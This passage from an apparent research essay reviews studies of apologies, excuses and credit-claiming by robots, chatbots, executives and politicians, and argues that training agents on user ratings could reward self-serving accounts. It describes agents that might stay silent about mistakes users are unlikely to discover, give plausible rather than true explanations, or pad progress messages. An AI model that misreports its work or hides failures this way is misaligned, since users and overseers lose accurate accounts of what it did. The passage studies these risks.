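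Some failures are too severe for an explanation to help. In *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust* (Correia, Guerra and colleagues, 2018), people and a NAO robot took turns placing pieces to solve seven-piece puzzles. In the middle of the third puzzle, the robot stuttered and froze for 50 seconds. It then either said that its speech module had failed or gave no explanation. Some pairs could continue the puzzle, while others had to start it again. The explanation reduced the loss of trust only for people who could continue.

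A faulty speech module is a cause inside the robot that the robot could not have controlled, like the lack of access to the forecast in the missed-flight case. If Correia's result applies to agents, "I had no access to the forecast" might satisfy a mother whose family had to run for their connection but not one whose family spent the night in a hotel. The rating model leaves out this difference because it counts every failure as −1.

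How human the machine seems may also matter. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves for a mistake, while machinelike agents did better when they blamed something external. They also cite research in which people gave higher ratings for intelligence, likeability and recovery from the error when an apology took full blame and conveyed empathy. An agent that chats in the first person presumably counts as humanlike, which is another reason to expect excuses to help it less than the rating model assumes.

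People can punish a denial they know is false. In *I Don't Believe You*, by Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 82 people played a ten-round shooting game against a NAO robot. The robot promised not to immobilise the player's spaceship, but did immobilise it in the third round. It then exclaimed either that it had hit the wrong button or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied immobilising the ship.

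In the next round, players could either immobilise the robot, which was worth 58 points on average, or choose an option worth 90 on average. People whose robot had celebrated and then denied the attack were significantly more likely to retaliate by immobilising it, even though this usually earned them fewer points.

This looks like the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found with the accountant, whose denial worked better than an apology after a failure of integrity. One difference is that viewers couldn't check the accountant's denial, whereas players had just watched the robot break its promise. The players' questionnaire answers may also have differed from their behaviour. Sebo and colleagues report that the effect of an apology or denial on trust depended on how the robot had presented its action, and Zhang reads the study as confirming Kim's pattern. If the players' answers did differ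 from their behaviour, a developer who looked only at the questionnaire would have missed some of their anger.

Together with the Pepper experiment, this suggests that people object to some false statements more than others. Pepper lost nothing measurable by wrongly blaming itself, while people retaliated against NAO for falsely denying what it had done. The games differ too much to compare directly, but if users do forgive false statements that go against the speaker's interests, their ratings would discourage only the false statements that favour the agent and that users can tell are false.

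### Apologies from language models

Most of the machines described so far followed short scripts written before language models were in common use. A chatbot built on a language model can write a different apology for every mistake and explain what went wrong. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to read conversations in which a user called Alice catches a chatbot making one of three mistakes. It gives the wrong time for a reservation, cites a research paper that doesn't exist, or suggests careers in nursing and teaching when Alice, who likes problem-solving and teamwork, wants to hear about engineering.

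Participants chose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An empathic one described how the mistake might affect Alice, and an explanatory one said what had caused it. The chatbot then gave the same corrected answer whichever apology they chose.

Ashktorab and colleagues ranked the apologies with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula as the reward model described earlier. The choices behind this ranking are the kind of data developers collect for RLHF, though nobody trained a chatbot on them. Of the experiments on machine apologies covered here, this one comes closest to showing what such training would reward.

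Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones. The order depended on the mistake:

- For the wrong reservation time, it was the same as the overall order, and all the differences were significant.
- For the career advice, people preferred the empathic apology to both of the others, and the explanatory one did no better than "I'm sorry".
- For the invented paper, none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

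The explanations may be part of the reason. After giving the wrong time, the chatbot admitted its own oversight, saying that it had not accounted for the time zone. After the career advice, it said that its assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought it was shifting the blame to the data. Across all three mistakes, about 12 percent of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained of excuses or blame-shifting. Others called the explanation unnecessary or said that it made the chatbot less credible.

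The researchers wrote the explanations, and participants could judge only whether they sounded plausible. A preference for explanatory apologies is therefore partly a preference for a plausible story, whether or not it is true. A chatbot trained on such choices would learn from them to give explanations, but not to find out what had gone wrong.

Participants also doubted that a chatbot could be responsible for what it does, rating its control over and responsibility for its own actions at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. In about 31 percent of their written explanations, they pointed to the people who make or use it. About 12 percent of the comments on the wrong reservation time attributed the error to something the user had done, such as giving unclear information. An agent that accepts the blame for a mistake like this may correct users who would otherwise blame themselves, but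 it may also lead them to overlook the company that built it.

People who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots tended to choose empathic apologies, while those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour tended to choose explanatory ones. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that a personal assistant could learn such preferences over time, but warn that chatbots' tendency to flatter users could make this harder. An agent that adapted its apologies to each user could also give two users different accounts of the same failure.

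In the studies described so far, the user always knew that something had gone wrong. An agent that discovers its own mistake before the user does has to decide whether to mention it. For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with a chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a webpage or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

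All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But people rated the source's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when the correction came from Drew, compared with 4.79 when it came from Dr. Kerry and 4.76 when it came from the webpage. Ratings of the source's expertise were similar, at 5.52, 4.72 and 4.78 respectively. The group sizes are uncertain because the reported tests imply that Sen and Lee analysed answers from only 102 people.

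Sen and Lee conclude that a chatbot can correct itself without damaging its credibility. Their experiment doesn't quite show that, because they did not measure the chatbot's credibility before the mistake or include a group that never learned of it. The chatbot may have lost less trust by correcting itself than when someone else exposed the error.

The missing group matters for an agent's incentives. Suppose that people who never heard about the mistake would have rated Drew's trustworthiness at 6.0, which is an invented figure. If q is the chance that someone else exposes the mistake, the expected score for staying silent is about

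6.0 − 1.2q

since exposure lowers the score to about 4.8. Correcting itself gives Drew about 5.6, which is better only if q is above one third. The chance that the mother finds out about the £60 connection is probably much lower than that. Training on her ratings could therefore teach an agent to admit mistakes that users are likely to discover and keep quiet about the rest.

The participants' comments also show how an admission can earn more trust than it should. One participant took the correction as evidence of a lasting improvement, saying it "tells me that he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." But the researchers had planned both the false claim and the correction, and Drew had learned nothing in between. By contrast, someone in the Dr. Kerry group thought Drew had been "super friendly" to hide that it wanted to lie.

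People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their beliefs more when Drew made the correction (r = 0.38), but not when the webpage or Dr. Kerry did. A friendly agent may be better at correcting a user's false belief about spinach, but the experiment did not test whether it would also be better at persuading a user that a storm was to blame.

### Credit after a success

All of these experiments are about mistakes, failures or broken promises. None tests the rating model's prediction about when an agent will claim credit and when it will give it away. Van der Hoorn and colleagues write that people find a robot more likeable when it credits its human partner for success, citing papers by Groom and colleagues and by Kaniarasu and Steinfeld. But the abstracts of both papers describe only robots assigning blame after something has gone wrong.

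The nearest evidence concerns a humanoid robot called MARC, which Biswas and Murray programmed to show self-serving bias when it played games. Their paper's title describes it as a robot that refuses to admit losing. According to van der Hoorn and colleagues, people empathised more with a robot that behaved this way. This suggests that people don't always dislike a boastful machine, though empathising with a robot is not the same as giving it credit.

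Giving the user credit may also backfire. Van der Hoorn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people seemed less capable when praised after a success and more capable when criticized after a failure. One possible reason is that praise suggests the speaker had expected little. If an agent congratulated the mother on choosing the cheapest fare, she might wonder why it thought that was difficult.

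An experiment could settle much of this by having people succeed at a task with an agent that claims the credit, shares it, gives it away or says nothing. Participants would need to state each party's share of responsibility and also give a rating from one to five. Van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest that future research include a robot that praises and one that blames nobody. If the rating model is right, these missing conditions matter most for agents that rarely fail.

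## Executives, politicians and firms judged by results

The experiments with robots and chatbots were nearly all about failure. Chief executives have to explain good years as well as bad ones in public, so researchers have decades of explanations to compare. Most annual reports include a letter to shareholders in which the chief executive discusses the year's results. Shareholders then decide whether to keep their shares, and the board decides what to pay the chief executive. Like the agent's closing message, the letter is written by the party being judged, after the results are known.

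*The Construction of Reality* (Hooghiemstra, 2003) explains that regulations largely determine what goes into a company's financial statements, which independent auditors verify, while the letter is mostly unregulated. Auditors only have to make sure that the letter doesn't conflict with the statements, so they would object to a wrong profit figure, but probably not to a letter that attributed the right figure to bad weather. Surveys suggest that readers care more about the narrative parts of the report than about the financial data, which many private investors can't follow.

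### Explanations in letters to shareholders

Researchers study these letters by finding passages that give a cause for a result, such as "sales rose because of our new plant". They record whether the result was good or bad and whether the cause was internal, such as a management decision, or external, such as the economy or the weather.

Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, coded 181 American letters this way and added Weiner's other two dimensions, stability and controllability. The letters came from 1972, a good year for the economy, and 1974, a bad one. The writers tended to give internal, stable and controllable causes for good results, and external, unstable and uncontrollable causes for bad ones. This pattern was stronger in 1974. Readers who believed these explanations would expect the good results to continue and the bad ones to pass.

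Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983), in *The justification of organizational performance*, compared the shareholder letters in the 1977 reports of 87 companies with high or low earnings per share. Both groups credited the company for good results and blamed the industry or the wider environment for bad ones, and the low earners did so somewhat more. The further a company's share price had fallen before the report came out, the more the company blamed outside causes in its letter. The chief executive's age, salary and years in the job made no significant difference.

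Later researchers found similar patterns outside the United States. Tsang (2002), in *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated Bettman and Weitz's analysis on 208 reports from Singapore. Tessarolo and colleagues coded letters from 49 Brazilian companies and found that 90 percent of the explanations for good performance cited causes inside the company, while 83 percent of those for bad performance cited outside causes.

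Accurate letters could also produce a large gap between these percentages, so the gap alone doesn't show that executives distort the facts. Suppose the market raises or lowers a company's profit by £20 million each year, with even odds, while management's decisions add £10 million in eight years out of ten and subtract £10 million in the other two. The market's effect is larger, so it determines whether each year is good or bad. An honest writer who mentioned management's decisions whenever they helped make the year good or bad would still credit them in 80 percent of good years and blame them in only 20 percent of bad ones.

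The same writer would also mention the market in every good year, so a better sign of distortion is how rarely executives credit outside causes for success. In the Brazilian letters, only about a tenth of the explanations for good performance were external, although half the letters came from a year when the economy was doing well.

Comparing companies in the same industry also helps separate excuses from real causes. Edward Bowman read the reports of 82 food-processing companies in the 1970s. The less successful ones complained about the weather and government price controls, while the more successful ones wrote about their own strategies. Such comparisons provide the consensus information in Kelley's test. Companies that face the same price controls can't use them to explain why they did worse than their rivals, though the weather may have hit some harder than others. The mining companies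 in Bettman and Weitz's sample, however, gave external causes for both good and bad results more often than companies in the other industries did. Metal prices greatly affect mining profits, so these explanations were apparently not just excuses.

The pattern also has exceptions. Hooghiemstra compared 278 letters from American, Dutch and Japanese companies and found that the explanations differed between cultures, as the experiments on individuals would suggest. Walter Aerts studied 50 Belgian companies' reports for 1983 and found that the companies credited themselves for good results but gave internal and external causes equally often for bad ones.

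Aerts also noticed that companies can explain a bad result without assigning responsibility to anyone. A company can write that profits fell because operating results declined and financial costs rose, which is close to arithmetic and leaves open who or what made costs rise. The companies preferred plain causal language only for their successes. In the case of the missed flight, the agent could truthfully write that "the delay exceeded the connection time" without mentioning the storm or its own choice of itinerary.

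### When executives accept blame

In 1984, Salancik and Meindl published the main challenge to the standard pattern. They followed 18 American companies for 18 years and separated those with stable results from those whose results rose and fell sharply. Executives in both groups took credit for good results, but only those at stable companies showed a bias toward blaming the environment for bad ones.

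Salancik and Meindl argue that these executives had little real control over their results and wanted to appear to have more. An executive who blames the market for a bad year admits that the market could cause another, but one who blames a decision can promise to make a better one. The rating model covers only how a user judges the task that has just ended, so it leaves out this concern with the future. If users also care whether the agent can prevent the next failure, an agent with an erratic record may gain by accepting blame even where it had little influence.

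Companies that accept blame may also do better later. The Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance* describes a 2004 study by Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens. Companies that took responsibility for poor performance in their annual reports had higher share prices a year later than companies that didn't. Lee, like Salancik and Meindl, thinks this is because companies that took responsibility seemed more in control. *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance* (Clapham and Schwenk, 1991) examined the letters of 20 electric and gas utilities over five years. According to Hooghiemstra, Clapham and Schwenk found that companies that blamed outside causes for bad results tended to perform worse afterwards, and so did the unstable companies in Salancik and Meindl's sample.

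None of this proves that the admissions raised share prices. An executive who has already found and fixed a problem can admit it at little risk, while one who doesn't know what went wrong may just blame the economy. The first company would then do better whatever it wrote in its letter. The year's delay also counts against Lee's explanation. Investors read an annual report within days or weeks, so if the admission itself impressed them, most of the effect should come soon after publication. A price a year later also reflects everything else that has happened to the company.

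The mother may also differ from shareholders in how she reacts to a controllable cause. In Weiner's account, such a cause makes a failure more annoying. It can also reassure shareholders, because someone can correct it before the next report. The mother has just spent a night in an airport hotel, and she may be angrier about the past than interested in the agent's future performance.

### Investors who check the excuse

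*Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?* (Kimbrough and Wang, 2014) examines whether investors believe managers' self-serving explanations of earnings. Managers presumably offer these explanations to make good earnings seem likely to last and bad earnings seem temporary.

Investors can check such explanations against public information. They can look at how other companies in the industry did in the same period and, as University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2014) reports, at how closely the company's earnings have moved with those of its industry and the market over time. For example, an airline that blames high fuel prices for a poor quarter is more plausible if other airlines also had a poor quarter and its profits usually rise and fall with theirs. Kimbrough and Wang found that share price reactions depended largely on whether the explanations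 passed these tests. An airline's claim to have succeeded through good management is more convincing if its rivals were struggling.

An experiment by Barton and Mercer, described by Emory University (2004), tested plausibility more directly. People read about a company that blamed its poor results on an earthquake. The epicentre was close to the company's stores in one version and far away in another. When it was close, people made less pessimistic predictions about the company's future because they thought the earthquake could have caused the losses. When it was far away, the excuse could backfire. The results and the company's explanation were the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from the epicentre's distance, which people could check.

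Managers still offer implausible explanations. In Accounting Today's *Investors prove wise at judging self-serving earnings explanations*, Kimbrough and Wang suggest that managers do so when they think they might persuade investors, even if investors end up seeing through them.

Even investors who make these comparisons can fail to notice that a company's account is selective. The comparisons help them check whether an outside cause was real, but not whether the company left out an internal one. The airline may truthfully blame fuel prices without mentioning that it turned down a chance to buy fuel in advance. If the mother looked up the weather, she would find that the storm had happened and might trust the agent more, but she still wouldn't learn about the £60 connection.

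### Incentive or honest mistake

Executives who credit themselves too much may believe what they write. Clapham and Schwenk favoured this interpretation, and their argument resembles Miller and Ross's explanation of self-serving bias, which does not depend on vanity. Tsang's Singapore data also fitted an explanation based on how executives process information. Bettman and Weitz's earlier data did not clearly favour either that explanation or a motive to look good.

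Later research found that self-serving explanations become more frequent in a crisis. *Self-serving bias in annual report narratives* concludes that managers use bad economic conditions to make themselves look as good as possible. But outside factors also cause more of the damage in a crisis, so accurate letters should blame them more often.

Stronger evidence that incentives affect what companies say comes from cases where an executive gains by making the company look worse. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the share price is £50 that day and later reaches £60, the option is worth £10 per share. If it had been £45 that day, the option would be worth £15. Chief executives therefore profit from a low share price when their options are granted. Ward and Graffin report results suggesting that, for this reason,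 they adjust the tone of their companies' press releases before a grant.

Vanity can't easily explain why an executive would play down the company's prospects. Playing them down also resembles the rating model's prediction that an agent will claim credit or give it away depending on the questions on the form. In both cases, the speaker's account changes with what earns the reward, rather than with what the speaker would generally like people to think.

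Executives also give reasons before the results exist. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2004), like earlier researchers, found that executives tend to attribute bad news in their earnings forecasts to external causes and good news to internal ones. An agent could similarly warn that "storms are common in March" when it makes the booking. The warning would prepare an excuse, but it would also give the mother a chance to ask for a longer connection, which an explanation the next morning would not.

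### What a fair reward would count

If words can change how much credit or blame someone gets, an employer may prefer to base rewards on other evidence. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which evidence is worth using. In his model, a principal, such as an employer, sees the result of an agent's work but not the agent's effort, and the result depends partly on chance. Economists call the agent's temptation to slack off in this situation moral hazard.

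Let x be the result, a the agent's effort and y some further signal. The signal has no value for setting the reward only if the joint probability of x and y can be split into two factors,

f(x, y | a) = g(x, a) × h(x, y)

where the second factor doesn't depend on effort. In other words, once the principal knows the result, the signal contains no further information about what the agent did. Duke University (2025) states the practical rule in its teaching notes: in every other case, the contract should include the signal. This is the informativeness principle.

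One consequence is that a signal can be worth using even if the agent has no influence on it. Suppose that half of all booking agents are careful and half careless, that one trip in five meets a storm, and that families miss their connections at these invented rates:

| | Clear weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 5% | 60% |
| Careless agent | 25% | 70% |

A careful agent's customers miss 16 percent of their connections overall, and a careless agent's miss 34 percent. Someone who knows only that a family missed its connection should put the chance that the agent was careless at 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.16), or 68 percent. The chance rises to 83 percent if the weather was clear and falls to 54 percent if there was a storm. The mother should take the storm into account even though the agent didn't cause it, because it changes how much she can learn about the agent from the missed flight.

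By contrast, the quality of the hotel should not affect the agent's reward if the airline chose the hotel. The closing message should not affect it either if careful and careless agents would have written the same one. The booking record should affect it, because only a careless agent is likely to have seen the safer connection and not mentioned it.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes the principle as probably the most robust result in the moral hazard literature. It also gives a new condition for cases where Holmström's mathematical method doesn't apply. His method checks whether an agent would gain by changing its effort slightly. Sometimes the agent is more tempted by a large change, such as not searching for other flights at all, and the new condition covers these cases.

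The principle describes how a well-informed principal should use a signal. It doesn't imply that people will interpret the signal correctly, and this version assumes the agent can't alter it. If the agent reported the weather itself, the principal would need to check the report.

### Pay for luck

For executives, the principle implies that boards should remove the effect of luck from pay where they can measure it. Suppose an oil company's profit rises by £100 million, but £80 million of the increase is due to a higher oil price and would have happened under any chief executive. A board that followed the principle would base the chief executive's bonus mainly on the other £20 million.

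In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether boards do this. They defined luck as observable shocks to a company's performance that the chief executive could not control, and used several measures of it. They estimated how much of each company's performance came from luck, and how much pay changed with that part. They estimated that pay responded as much to a dollar of performance that came from luck as to a dollar of performance in general. On that estimate, the bonus in the example would rise as much for the £80 million as if the chief executive had earned it.

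Bertrand and Mullainathan suspected that some chief executives had gained control over how their boards set pay. This fits their finding that better governed companies paid less for luck. Other economists have since suggested that a boom brings executives better job offers, so a company may have to pay for luck to keep its executives.

*Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation* (2003), an early version of Garvey and Milbourn's paper, explains why pay that moves with the market isn't a gift in itself. Investors earn a positive return on shares on average as compensation for the risk of losing money, and executives whose pay follows the market up and down get the same compensation for the same risk. They gain something extra only if their pay rises in good times and the board protects them in bad times.

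*Asymmetric benchmarking in compensation* (Garvey and Milbourn, 2006) concluded that executives were "rewarded for good luck but not penalized for bad". According to WashU's *Corporate governance has dark side and bright side*, some companies gave executives more stock options when the market fell but did not give them fewer when it rose. CFA Institute (2015) summarises later research with similar findings. Boards either compared chief executives with their industry or rewarded them for luck, depending on which led to higher pay, but did not do both at once. Strong pay committees did more than weak ones to prevent this selective treatment.

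The asymmetry is disputed, however. *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, 2022) reports that pay rises by about as much with good luck as it falls with bad luck. The disagreement is partly about method. To estimate how much of a company's performance is luck, researchers must choose, among other things, how to measure performance and which companies to compare. *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* identifies at least nine such choices in the first step alone. Its result challenges the claim that boards excuse bad luck, but not the claim that they pay for luck.

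The difference matters for an agent that can influence its rating. In the rating model, suppose again that the agent's true share of responsibility is 0.5 and that 60 percent of its tasks succeed. An evaluator who leaves luck out of the rating uses the true share, while one who treats luck as the agent's own work uses a share of 1.

| How the evaluator treats luck | Share after success | Share after failure | Mean rating |
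|---|---|---|---|
| Removes it from the rating | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Rewards good luck and punishes bad luck | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Rewards good luck and excuses bad luck | 1 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

A user who always judged by the result, as in the second row, would ignore the agent's explanations, so the agent would have to succeed more often to get a higher rating. But if mentioning the storm can persuade that user to excuse failures, the agent moves to the third row and gains 0.4 without performing any better. If Garvey and Milbourn are right, some boards already judge chief executives this way. If the Drexel researchers are right, excuses help chief executives less than the letters to shareholders suggest.

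### Politicians and the credit for public money

Voters have less information than boards do. Political scientists have long argued that members of the United States Congress claim credit because few constituents would otherwise know what they had done. *Credit Claiming* (2025) cites a survey that found essentially no correlation between how effective members were at making laws and how effective their constituents thought they were. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) adds that accomplishments in Congress still bring members little support, even though social media have made them easier to publicise.

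Staying silent about work that others can't see therefore affects how they judge it. A legislator who mentions a real accomplishment gives voters information they need, and a booking agent does the same for users when it mentions that it found a good fare after a long search. A rule against claiming credit would leave users thinking that nothing difficult had happened.

Voters may reward a politician's claim of credit more than the accomplishment itself. Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012) studied how constituents respond when legislators announce spending in their district. The announcements built more support than other nonpartisan messages did, but constituents responded more to the number of messages than to the amount of money the legislator claimed to have secured. A legislator with one $10 million grant could therefore win more support by announcing it in ten instalments than in a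 single message.

Gerber, Patashnik and Tucker (2022) point out that voters may care about the size of a grant but not know what counts as large. Similarly, a user who doesn't know how many fares an agent normally compares can't tell whether "I compared 400 fares" is as impressive as it sounds. If ratings depended on the number of such claims, an agent would learn to send more progress messages, whether or not it had made more progress.

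Legislators usually have at least some influence on spending in their district. In *Foreign Aid and Undeserved Credit Claiming*, Cruz and Schneider (2016) studied an exception, aid projects in the Philippines for which a poverty threshold determined which municipalities were eligible. According to the lecture slides *Foreign Aid*, local politicians could do little to influence who got a project or to move money around in response. If they got credit anyway, favouritism would be an unlikely reason.

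Cruz and Schneider argue that local politicians can nonetheless improve their chances of re-election by claiming credit for such projects with voters who don't know how the aid was allocated. This comes closer than the letters to a test with a known right answer, because a mayor can't have earned credit for a grant that depended on a poverty threshold, whereas an executive may have earned credit for a good year. Voters may still have had reasons to support the mayor, since they may have thought the mayor had managed the project well after it arrived or could attract another.

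An agent often has similar chances to claim credit for results it did little to produce. If an airline has a sale on the day the mother asks for flights, any agent would find a low fare. The agent could truthfully tell her, "I found you a fare 30 percent below the usual price," and she would have no reason to suspect that the saving came from the sale.

### From executives to agents

Executives and politicians want money, status and another term in office, and they may also want to think well of themselves. Training on ratings can change a language model even if it has none of these motives. Whether audiences reward executives for blaming the economy is therefore more useful for predicting what training will do than why executives do it. Voters seem to reward claims of credit, but investors seem to discount explanations that don't fit the data.

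An agent may be able to shape credit and blame more than the letters suggest. An executive writes one letter a year and can't easily tell whether a particular sentence affected the share price. A widely used agent may send thousands of closing messages a day, each with its own rating, and training on those ratings could favor wording whose advantage is too small for an executive to notice. But executives start with a reason to protect themselves, while a model starts with habits from its training, which may include making the kinds of excuses found in annual reports.

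An executive who invents an explanation risks a lawsuit, hostile questions from analysts and the loss of a career. This is presumably one reason letters to shareholders tend to be selective instead of false. A model has no career to lose, and the deploying company's reputation and legal duties restrain it only if the company checks its messages and corrects what it finds. Reassuring evidence about executives, such as the higher share prices of companies that accepted blame, may therefore not apply to agents.

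Investors also have more information than the mother does. They have accounts from rival companies, years of past results and analysts who are paid to compare them. She knows about only one booking and one storm, so she is more like a voter who sees a new road and a mayor standing next to it.

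## How language models explain failures

Language models learn from people's writing, including the excuses in it, which should make them more likely to blame something other than themselves for a failure. But developers also train models to be agreeable to users, which should make them less likely to blame the user. Several groups of researchers have studied the combined effect by showing models a failed task and asking what went wrong.

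### The same failure in two roles

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested language models for the actor-observer asymmetry, which people show mainly for bad events. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in ten areas, such as coding, translation and customer service, and told it to leave the cause of each failure open. In half the records, one agent made a plan and another carried it out. In the other half, a person gave an agent instructions. In one of these, a coding task, the dispute was over what "clean up" meant.

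Six models each read every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, assigned the role. Each time, the model had to choose between an internal cause, such as a gap in the agent's logic, and an external one, such as vague instructions. A model showed the asymmetry on a record if it chose the external cause as the agent and the internal cause as the reviewer.

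In the records with a human user, GPT-5 did this for 22 of 100, the small model Qwen3-4B for 29 and GPT-5.1 for 5. Models' answers can vary between runs, so some would change even if the role made no difference, but chance should produce changes in both directions equally often. GPT-5 made the opposite change only once, so its asymmetry is very unlikely to be noise. GPT-5.1 also made the opposite change once, but its asymmetry could be noise, because a split at least as uneven as five to one happens by chance about one time in five.

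The table shows the total number of records, out of 100, in which each model blamed the agent. These totals are sums of Li and colleagues' categories and are not included in the figures above.

| Model | User's instructions, model as agent | User's instructions, model as reviewer | Another agent's plan, model as agent | Another agent's plan, model as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 45 | 65 |
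| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 43 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 96 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 39 | 62 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 32 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 35 | 61 |

As the first column shows, all six models blamed themselves for most of these failures rather than simply passing the blame to users. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94 records and never chose an external cause from both viewpoints, but it blamed itself in only 45 records when the instructions came from another agent. Training may have taught these models that accusing a user leads to lower ratings, as the rating model predicts, whereas a planning agent gives no ratings. However, the two sets of records describe different kinds of failure, and Li and colleagues leave the pattern for further study.

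These results don't show who was really at fault. GPT-5.1 wrote the records to be ambiguous, but ambiguous cases can still lean one way. If the agent was usually more likely to be at fault, GPT-5.1's 94 reflects good judgment, and the models that blamed users more often were wrong more often. If fault was evenly split, GPT-5.1 accepted a lot of blame that belonged to users.

The forced choice also makes the number of changed answers a poor guide to how far the role moved a model's judgment. A model that puts the agent's share of responsibility at 0.55 has to give the same answer as one that puts it at 0.95. Lowering the share from 0.55 to 0.45 therefore changes the answer, while lowering it from 0.95 to 0.6 does not. "External" also covers both the user and circumstances, although blaming one reduces goodwill toward the agent by a very different amount than blaming the other in the rating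 model. Finally, the models had only read that they did the failed work and had not actually done any of it.

### Rewarding the right explanation

Li and colleagues used failures with a known cause to check whether explanations were correct. Their system first searches for evidence and then uses it to answer a question. A failure was external to the answering component if the search missed evidence the answer required, and internal if all the evidence was there but the answer was still wrong. One set of questions was about financial reports, and the other required database queries.

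GPT-5.1 then wrote examples of reasoning in three steps, which the researchers call thesis, antithesis and synthesis. The reasoning starts with the explanation that the role suggests, such as an agent's complaint that it lacked evidence. It then checks this explanation against the evidence, and finally settles on a cause. Each question had one example that started from a defensive agent and one that started from a critical reviewer, and both ended with the same cause. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate these examples and then continued with reinforcement learning, using the reward

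R = R₁ + 2R₂ + 4R₃

where R₁ is for following the three steps, R₂ for naming the right cause and R₃ for answering the question correctly. The table shows how often each version of the model named the right cause and how often it showed the asymmetry, in percent.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Right cause, financial | Asymmetry, financial | Right cause, database | Asymmetry, database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
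| Asked in both roles | 50.0 | 22.7 | 35.4 | 22.2 |
| Told to use the three steps | 57.6 | 14.1 | 45.8 | 15.6 |
| Trained to imitate the examples | 67.7 | 12.4 | 61.2 | 10.6 |
| Also rewarded, but not for the right cause | 65.5 | 16.8 | 56.3 | 27.2 |
| Also rewarded for all three | 71.2 | 5.4 | 61.4 | 10.2 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to an agent that is rewarded for results. Rewarding right answers without rewarding right explanations left the model with more asymmetry than imitation alone did, and more than twice as much on the database questions. Excuses became more common even though they were not rewarded. Rewarding the right cause but not the right answer raised the asymmetry nearly as much, to 15.9 and 22.8 percent, so the increase may come from unbalanced rewards in general.

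The improvement from full training is also less clear than it looks. In the two-role tests, the researchers told the model to act as a defensive executor or a critical observer, so part of the original asymmetry may have come from those instructions. The system had answered most of the database test questions correctly, so a model that always said "no fault" would have been right 65 percent of the time. If the accuracy figures count every case equally, that is better than the trained model's 61.4 percent.

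Li and colleagues also gave the ambiguous records to the model trained on financial questions. Where two agents had worked together, it showed the asymmetry in 11 records, compared with 29 for the original Qwen3-4B. Where a person had given the instructions, it blamed the agent less often than any other model tested. They take this to mean that the model had stopped favouring the user and started following the evidence. But these records have no right answer, so the training may just have made the model more willing to blame users. If users react as Pepper's partners did when the robot blamed them, later training on their ratings would make the model less willing to do so.

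### Credit for joint results

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* studied pairs of agents that explained outcomes they had helped produce, including successes. In each round of a foraging game, two agents each chose one of nine locations, and locations with more food carried a higher risk of meeting a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each agent then rated its own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1. All 800 agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, instructed to be cautious, neutral or bold.

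On average, the share of credit that agents gave themselves for successes was 0.031 higher than the share of blame they gave themselves for failures. Among people who had played the same game, the gap was 0.081. The researchers call this gap egocentric bias, though a difference between credit and blame is closer to self-serving bias. In the rating model, if users accepted shares with a gap of 0.031 centred on 0.5, the agent's mean rating would rise by only 0.03, compared with 0.4 from the reworded messages in the original example.

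The average is small, but agents and people differed more in how much blame the bolder partner accepted. An agent took more responsibility when it had chosen a riskier location than its partner, which makes sense because its choice had increased the pair's risk. After a failure, however, agents took only 0.036 more of the blame for each step by which they had been bolder, while people took 0.066 more. After a success, agents took 0.049 more of the credit per step and people took 0.042 more. An agent three steps bolder than its partner would therefore accept about 0.11 more of the blame, compared with about 0.20 more for a person.

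The agents had no user to please, so these habits presumably come from Llama's earlier training. Their statements were also a poor guide to how they played. People who cared more about their partner's results showed a smaller gap between credit and blame, but among agents this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers warn against relying on agents' own reports to oversee them.

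Models seem more generous when they explain what happens to other people. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three models to choose whether effort, ability, task difficulty or luck explained why named people had succeeded or failed, for instance in a mathematics competition. The models tended to choose effort or ability for successes and difficulty or luck for failures, which is how people tend to explain their own results. A model that treated its users this way would praise the mother's choice of fare after a good trip and blame the storm after a bad one.

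The smallest model, Aya Expanse 8B, tended to attribute both successes and failures to difficulty and luck, while the two larger models leaned towards effort and ability. Explanations also varied with the gender and background suggested by a person's name. The models often attributed failures to internal causes when the person was presented as Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean. An agent with the same tendency could blame one user and excuse another when identical requests fail.

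### How well models find the cause

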